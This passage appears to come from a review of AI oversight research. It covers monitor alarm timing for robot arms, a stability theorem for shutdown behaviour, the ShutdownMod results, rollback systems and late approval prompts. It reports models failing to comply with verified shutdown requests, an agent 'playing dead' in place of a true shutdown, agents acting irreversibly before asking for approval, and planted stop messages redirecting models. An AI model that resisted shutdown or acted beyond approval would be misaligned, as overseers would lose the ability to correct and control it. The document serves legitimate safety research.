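| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise in its movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise in its movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the set of interventions available. It also depends on the deadline, because the script uses up steps that the arm could have spent on the task. Adding an intervention to the set never makes a state less recoverable, since people can still choose the old ones, but replacing one intervention with another can, as the last two rows show.

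*CheckVLA* (2026) had already used a similar measure, an "irreversibility time" after which none of the repairs it tested restores success. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead test every checkpoint, because the chance of rescue does not always fall steadily. In the repeated analysis, the chance fell and then rose again in 8 of the 20 failures when the arm used the script. An arm can be in a bad position at step 30 and a better one at step 40, so an intervention before the last recoverable state may still fail.

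### When the alarm comes too late

A monitor can rescue a run only if it raises the alarm while the run is still recoverable. The researchers tested several monitors, including one that tracks how long the arm has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checkpoints. When the only option was to continue, every monitor raised the alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable state.

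Alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the chance to recover usually ended so early in the run that most possible alarm times came after it. The result is therefore less bad than it sounds, but a monitor timed no better than chance is still of little use to an operator.

The operator also needs time to respond. Suppose an arm takes two steps a second and drops a block. The script would work at any checkpoint up to step 64 but at none after it. If the alarm sounds at step 40, the operator has 24 steps, or 12 seconds, to start the script. An operator who takes 10 seconds starts it at step 60 and saves the run. One who takes 15 seconds starts it at step 70, which is too late. In general, the intervention works only if

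alarm step + response time in steps ≤ last recoverable step.

A less effective script that worked only up to step 50 would leave the operator 5 seconds. If the alarm sounded at step 133, the average for the movement monitor on OpenVLA-OFT's failures, even an instant response would be too late. Pausing the arm automatically at the alarm would give the operator more time, but only if the deadline can be postponed and nothing else is moving, such as a block rolling towards the edge of a table.

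A more sensitive monitor would raise alarms earlier but interrupt more runs that were going well. The researchers compared restarting at every alarm with never intervening, and counted each restart as a loss equal to ten typical successful runs. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would then do better than never intervening only if it raised false alarms in less than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. For the movement monitor on OpenVLA-OFT's altered tasks, the limit was about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%.

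The calculation counts only lost time and restarts. If an unnoticed failure could injure somebody, a much higher rate of false alarms would be acceptable. The simulated failures were all timeouts, so they don't show how early people would have to act to prevent an injury or a broken machine. People also can't restore a real workshop from a checkpoint to find out what would have worked.

### Whether a check carries over to a changed environment

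Developers usually test an agent in one environment and use it in another. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) asked when an agent that shuts down during testing will also shut down in use.

The definition of safety uses a designated set of safe states, such as those in which the agent is off, that the agent can never leave once it enters them. An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every policy that scores within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Because the definition covers all these policies, the result applies to any sufficiently capable agent pursuing the given reward, however it was built.

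To compare environments, they first define a distance between states. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar next states:

d(s, s′) = max over a of [c_R × |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c_T × W(P(s, a), P′(s′, a))].

R and R′ are the rewards in the two environments, and P and P′ give the probabilities of the next states. W measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the same distance d between the next states. The weights c_R and c_T sum to 1. If c_R is 0.1 and c_T is 0.9, two states whose rewards differ by 0.1 and whose next states are equivalent are 0.01 apart. If their next states were 0.5 apart, the distance would be 0.46.

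The distance between two environments is found by matching every state in each with its nearest counterpart in the other and taking the largest gap. The theorem then says that for every (N, ε)-safe environment there is a number δ such that another environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if

- it is less than δ away from the first, and
- its safe states are more than √δ away from all its other states.

For example, suppose every policy within 2 points of the best shuts down within 10 steps on average in the test environment. In a sufficiently similar environment that meets the second condition, every policy within 1 point of the best shuts down within 11 steps on average.

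The second condition excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose the changed environment replaces the off state with a sleep mode from which the agent wakes with 0.1% probability at each step. The two states are very close by this distance, but the off state is permanent and the sleep mode lasts 1,000 steps on average. A sleeping agent would stay inactive throughout about 90% of 100-step tests. The researchers prove that without the second condition, an arbitrarily small change can produce an environment in which no near-optimal policy ever reaches a safe state.

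The guarantee is narrow in other ways. The permitted change may be too small to be useful, and an agent may resist shutdown for a while before shutting down. The definition doesn't mention a human request. An environment in which every action carries a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown counts as safe with N equal to a million, although nobody would consider that adequate control.

The theorem also requires designers to know which reward the agent pursues. Many reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour in training equally well but differ in situations it has never met. Thorstad discusses a result by Krakovna and Kramár, who construct a new situation in which most of these functions would not favour shutdown. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them, it has probably learned one that would not favour shutdown there.

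A second theorem needs no reward function and covers agents with a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. It limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the environment changes. For small enough changes, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

(1 / (1 − λ)) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ)) × the number of safe states.

λ is below 1, and it is larger the longer the agent can go on before its fate is settled. If λ is 0.99 and there is one safe state, the factor is 10,100, so a change of 0.00001 could lower the probability by up to about 10 percentage points. The size of a change is summed over all states and transitions, so it quickly becomes large in a realistic model. Better models may also distinguish tests from real use more sharply, which increases the distance between the two environments as the model represents them.

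Later experiments indicate how much shutdown behaviour varies in practice, though they don't measure these distances. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and observed how seven models responded. They ran 63,000 tests across a software-repair benchmark, a command-line benchmark and a set of real conversations with developers. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

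Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of software-repair tests, 11.7% of command-line tests and 6.1% of developer-session tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rates were 3.6%, 8.5% and 1.7%. Four other models stayed at or below 1.1% in every setting. So a low rate in one kind of work didn't guarantee a low rate in another.

Whether the model could verify a request also mattered. In a smaller set of tests without signatures, Fable 5's rate on command-line tasks was 23%, compared with zero when it could verify requests. Some caution about unverified requests is appropriate, because an agent that obeys every stop message can be stopped by anyone. When Biyani and colleagues placed unauthorised stop messages in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. But in the developer sessions, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request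 was genuine.

### Pause and rollback in software agents

Agents that work on computers have an advantage over robot arms, because software can often restore an earlier state exactly. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's files and its context (the instructions, messages and results it is working from) at every decision. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it can return to an earlier point with a summary of what went wrong.

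They tested this from 50 states in which agents had failed repeatedly. Agents that continued from there completed 8% of the tasks, while agents that could rewind completed 30%. On the full set of 82 engineering tasks, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the system restored the context but not the files, the rate was 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding.

The timing of a restart also matters for software agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated how restarting at different points would affect their success rate. Restarting at the best point identified from repeated trial runs raised the expected rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting where a language model judged that the run had gone wrong lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. The models often chose a point too late in failed runs, and they interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

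AgentRewind leaves the decision to rewind to the agent, so it makes the agent more capable without giving people more control. TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen, is instead designed to let the user pause the agent, change the goal or roll back earlier actions (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *Task-State Governance*). After the user changes something, the system discards any action the agent had proposed under the old instructions, but it can't recall an action it has already sent.

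In automated tests, TaskVM met the requirements for pausing and stopping in all 36 tasks. It restored the earlier state in 4 of the 6 cases that called for it. A separate model checks the screen before the system accepts a task as finished. This check contributed to a running time about 2.2 times that of a simpler agent.

Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs, once with TaskVM and once through a chat window. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM and two with chat. However, at least in this staged setting, their interventions met the requirements at the critical moment equally often with both interfaces, in 12 of 35 scored cases each.

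A successful rollback can also return the agent to the wrong state. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document and then a newer version that fails a check. After a crash, restoring the newest version brings back the rejected one. The agent may repair it later, in which case the finished document won't show the mistake. The paper therefore requires the system to approve a saved state and the next action together, or to halt if no permitted combination exists. Even if the approved version is sound, repeating the interrupted action could duplicate a payment.

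Their tests, which included 20 paired file tasks, used rules supplied in advance, so they show that such a check can work but not that designers will write the right rules. The survey *Always-On Agents* adds that restoring an old state can revive a permission that was meant to expire. It found no shared benchmark for comparing systems that save and restore agents. *SecondChance* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests how well agents recover from errors. It checks that each saved state has been restored correctly before the agent acts, and counts a case as not recovered if the model's software rejects the restored history.

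### Approval after an irreversible act

Rollback can undo changes only to what the system controls. AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's workspace but can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. Before a rollback, TaskVM warns the user about effects it can't undo automatically. People have to intervene before an irreversible action is taken.

Many systems ask a person for approval, but this gives the person control only if refusing can still change the outcome. Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that if an agent commits an irreversible action before it asks, the interaction is "notification rather than control". If an agent emails a company's customers and then asks the manager whether it should have, the manager's answer may affect what the agent does next, but the emails have already been sent.

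A request for approval can also come too late even if the visible act hasn't happened yet. In the migration example, an agent might start the countdown to wiping the old server and then ask the manager whether to wipe it. If nobody can cancel the countdown, the manager's last chance to prevent the wipe was before the countdown started. Zhu and Cai warn more generally that approval prompts may appear after the meaningful decision has been made.

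The agent must also wait for the answer. In the study of TaskVM, people took a median of 66 seconds to intervene with chat and 85 seconds with TaskVM, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent that acts every five seconds and keeps working while it waits would take 13 to 17 more steps in that time. If one of those steps is irreversible, the answer would come too late to prevent it, even if the prompt appeared in time.
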